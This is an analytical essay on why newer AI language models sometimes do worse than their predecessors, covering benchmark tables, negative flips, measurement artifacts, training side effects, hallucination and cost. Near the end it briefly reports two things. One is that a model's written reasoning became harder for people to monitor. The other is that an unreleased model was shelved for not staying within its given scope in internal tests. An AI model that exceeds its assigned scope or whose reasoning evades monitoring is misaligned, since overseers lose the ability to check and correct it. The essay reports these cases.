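In November 2026, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The Polish news article *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, from Tabletowo, lists OpenAI's scores and costs for both, along with those of Claude Fable 5.2, which had come out eight days earlier.

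| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 72.8%, $60.05 | 78.3%, $2.89 | 73.0%, $1.32 |
| AutomationBench | 51.4%, $4.64 | 52.4%, $0.83 | 41.2%, $0.21 |
| BenchCAD Core | 83.5%, $50.77 | 82.5%, $5.43 | 73.1%, $1.60 |
| FrontierCode | 45.6%, $44.70 | 44.2%, $5.97 | 43.8%, $1.29 |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | 7.2%, $39.84 | 15.0%, $6.35 | 11.1%, $1.92 |
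| Terminal-Bench Science | 73.3%, $45.21 | 77.1%, $7.15 | 68.0%, $2.21 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper on all six tests and better on four. It loses the other two by 1.0 and 1.4 points.

The costs exaggerate the difference, because OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum and most expensive setting on Agents' Last Exam, but ran Astra at its second-highest (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. A slightly lower setting can cost much less for almost the same score. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort but only ties with its rivals one setting lower, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

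GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matches OpenAI's earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a much lower cost. BusinessToday's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% on Terminal-Bench Science at $23.80 per task. About six weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale, its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 68.0% at $2.21. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. That implies a score of 73.1% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73.0% for GPT-6.2 Sol at less than a sixth of the cost. GPT-6.2 Sol does not strictly dominate GPT-6 Astra, which is 0.1 points ahead on both tests, but few buyers would pay several times as much for that difference.

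GPT-6.2 Sol has the same token prices as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 5.3 points higher on OpenAI's internal test of long office projects. But a single test chosen by OpenAI can't show whether the newer model got worse at other tasks.

### New errors behind a higher average

A newer model may score higher on a test but fail questions that the older one answered correctly. The change in score is a net figure, so a gain of 3 points could mean that, out of every 100 questions, the newer model gained 3 correct answers and lost none, or that it gained 10 and lost 7. The second case is much more disruptive for a company that has built a product around the older model.

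In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers for negative flips, their term for examples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They reduced these flips with a selective form of distillation. The new model learns to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one classified correctly, which makes it less likely to copy the old one's mistakes. The new model had fewer negative flips and kept its higher accuracy.

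Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. After an update, they trained a small set of extra parameters to keep the new model consistent with the old one where the old one was right. The largest reduction in negative flips was 40%, seen in updates including one from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so at least some of the new errors were avoidable.

Some answers flip from right to wrong by chance. If a model answers each question correctly in 80% of attempts, about 16% of the questions (0.8 × 0.2) will go from right to wrong between two runs, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers have to run both models several times on each question to separate these flips from real losses. An apparent regression on a whole benchmark can also come from the way the test works.

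### When the measurement is at fault

The best-known report of a model getting worse partly reflects how the researchers measured performance. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In their first test, accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of generated programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

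Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the first test was prime. A model that answers "prime" more often would therefore look better at mathematics without being better at it. They also noted that the June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running unedited. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one.

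But the reply doesn't explain the whole drop. With equal numbers of primes and non-primes, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. The researchers attribute part of this to the June version being less responsive to a request to reason step by step. A user who relied on that prompt did get less accurate answers, though a different prompt might have restored the accuracy.

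Smaller apparent losses often disappear on closer inspection. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.9% for Opus 4.5. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the difference is half a task, and a short prompt raised the newer model's score to 81.4%. Opus 4.6 also did worse on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, but improved when it ran at high instead of maximum effort. Mowshowitz adds that choosing the better setting after seeing the results would be cherry-picking.

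Opus 4.6 costs the same per token as Opus 4.5, which is priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. But it generated about twice as many output tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Part of its advantage on other tests may come from the extra spending.

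Testers can disagree about whether a newer model does worse than its predecessor on a benchmark. In OpenAI's tables, GPT-6 Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all 38 rows that list both, including DeepSWE, where Astra scores 74.1% and Sol 72.7%. Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol on the same benchmark, presumably with different software and settings around the models. Both sources found that Astra leads by about 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so that gain seems solid, but it is unclear which model is better on DeepSWE.

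General indexes are just as sensitive to the choice of tests. Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index that OpenAI quoted at Astra's launch. Less than a week later, both scored 53 on a revised version. By November, after another revision, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Astra went from 4.5 points behind to 8 points ahead mainly because the tests in the index changed.

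GPT-6 Astra's position relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed in the same way. At launch, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described Astra as performing about as well as Sol at a higher price. After the first revision, Astra led Sol by 6 points. Changes in grading seem to matter less than changes in the tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades some of the answers, most scores moved by less than a point.

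### Losses that come from training

InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), is the classic case of a real regression at nearly equal cost. Training the largest GPT-3 model to follow instructions took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain it and left the number of parameters unchanged, so neither training nor inference became much more expensive.

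People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English.

Ouyang and colleagues then mixed some of the original pretraining text into the new training. This removed most of the performance loss and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The change took a little more training compute and didn't make the model more expensive to run. Most of the loss was therefore an avoidable side effect of the training method.

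GPT-4 lost a different property, calibration, during post-training. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between probability and accuracy on part of MMLU was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. Exam scores alone would not have revealed this loss, because the average on multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7% before post-training to 74.0% after.

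This loss of calibration may be easy to repair. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found similarly poor calibration in an Anthropic model trained on human preferences. Raising the temperature of its output probabilities largely fixed the problem. The repair takes almost no computation, but the user needs access to the model's probabilities, which sellers often withhold.

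OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, is harder to classify. The o3 system card gives the following results for o3 and its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |

At launch, o3 cost a third less per token than o1. OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 attempted 63% of them and o3 92%. Of the additional 29 points, 12 were right and 17 wrong. Whether o3 is the better model depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. But o3 was also right less often when it did answer, about 64% of the time compared with about 75% for o1.

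Later models show that more correct answers don't have to come with more hallucinations. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it either answers wrongly or declines to answer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* confirms that the two had the same price. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

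However, newer systems do not always improve on every measure. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but hallucinated more. In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reported that all three GPT-5.6 models had moved past GPT-5.5 on the frontier of average score and cost per task, so a buyer who relied on the average would have missed the increase in hallucination.

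Developers sometimes admit that a newer model got worse at something because they prioritized other skills. After users complained about GPT-5.2's writing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I think we just screwed that up". He explained that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning and programming and had limited capacity for anything else, according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*. The constraint he described was the developers' time, so he gave no reason to think that better programming requires worse writing.

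GPT-6 Astra's drop on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, may also come from how OpenAI trained it. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would lose about 56% of direct comparisons. It took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45. If Astra stops too early, asking it to keep working might restore the quality but would use up part of the saving.

Astra's loss to Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam is still unexplained. The cause could be OpenAI's training data, the search tools each model had, or a difference in stored knowledge. It doesn't look like a limit on every model at Astra's price. Opus 5, at half the price of Fable 5, scored almost as well as the Fable models, so a score in the sixties did not require the most expensive model.

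Other developers' leading models are also weaker than rivals at some tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored a point higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the November index and cost several dollars less per task. But it was worse than Opus 5.5 at programming and behind three other companies' models on knowledge work. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench by 53.9% to 51.4% in Anthropic's own table.

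### Losses that a fixed cost may impose

A loss is harder to reverse when the newer model has less capacity or does less computation. In November 2024, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its price and said the new version was better at creative writing. *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (Digital Trends, 2024) reports Artificial Analysis's measurements of the new version.

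| Measure | August 2024 version | November 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 51% | 39% |
| MATH | 78% | 69% |
| Output tokens per second | about 80 | about 180 |

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a 12-point fall is about 2.4 standard errors and, together with the fall on MATH, is unlikely to be chance. Artificial Analysis concluded from the higher speed that the new version was probably a smaller model. If so, OpenAI's cost per answer had fallen while the customer's price stayed the same. The newer version would then be at a different point on the frontier of capability and computation, and restoring the old scores would probably mean running the larger model again. The new version was worse for a customer who cared only about price and accuracy, but for one who also cared about speed or writing, neither version was better in every respect.

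Shorter reasoning can make a model cheaper to use but harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so people have more trouble checking how it reached an answer. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes and partly to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Fewer steps also mean fewer tokens, and Astra used about a third as many as Sol on the programming tasks that Artificial Analysis ran. Part of the decline in monitorability may therefore come from the same change that made Astra cheaper to use. If so, a developer could reverse that part by having the model write out more of its reasoning, but would have to pay for the extra tokens.

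A model can also fall short in ways its benchmark scores don't measure. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the scope it was given in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale with higher benchmark scores and lower token prices than GPT-6 Astra, but Mowshowitz finds it poor at working out what a user wants, and he describes most of the user feedback he collected as negative. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making the new models "nice to work with". User comments are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but the scores in OpenAI's launch tables are not designed to measure how nice a model is to work with.

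While an older model remains on sale, a buyer can keep using it at the old price for the tasks it does better. In 2024, Artificial Analysis advised developers not to move work from the August version of GPT-4o to the November one without careful testing. Maintaining two models takes some effort, and it helps only if the buyer can tell in advance which model suits a task. Once the developer withdraws the older model, the buyer loses this option, and the frontier can move backwards for some tasks. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic has said that it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so customers have at least a year to find out which tasks a successor does worse.
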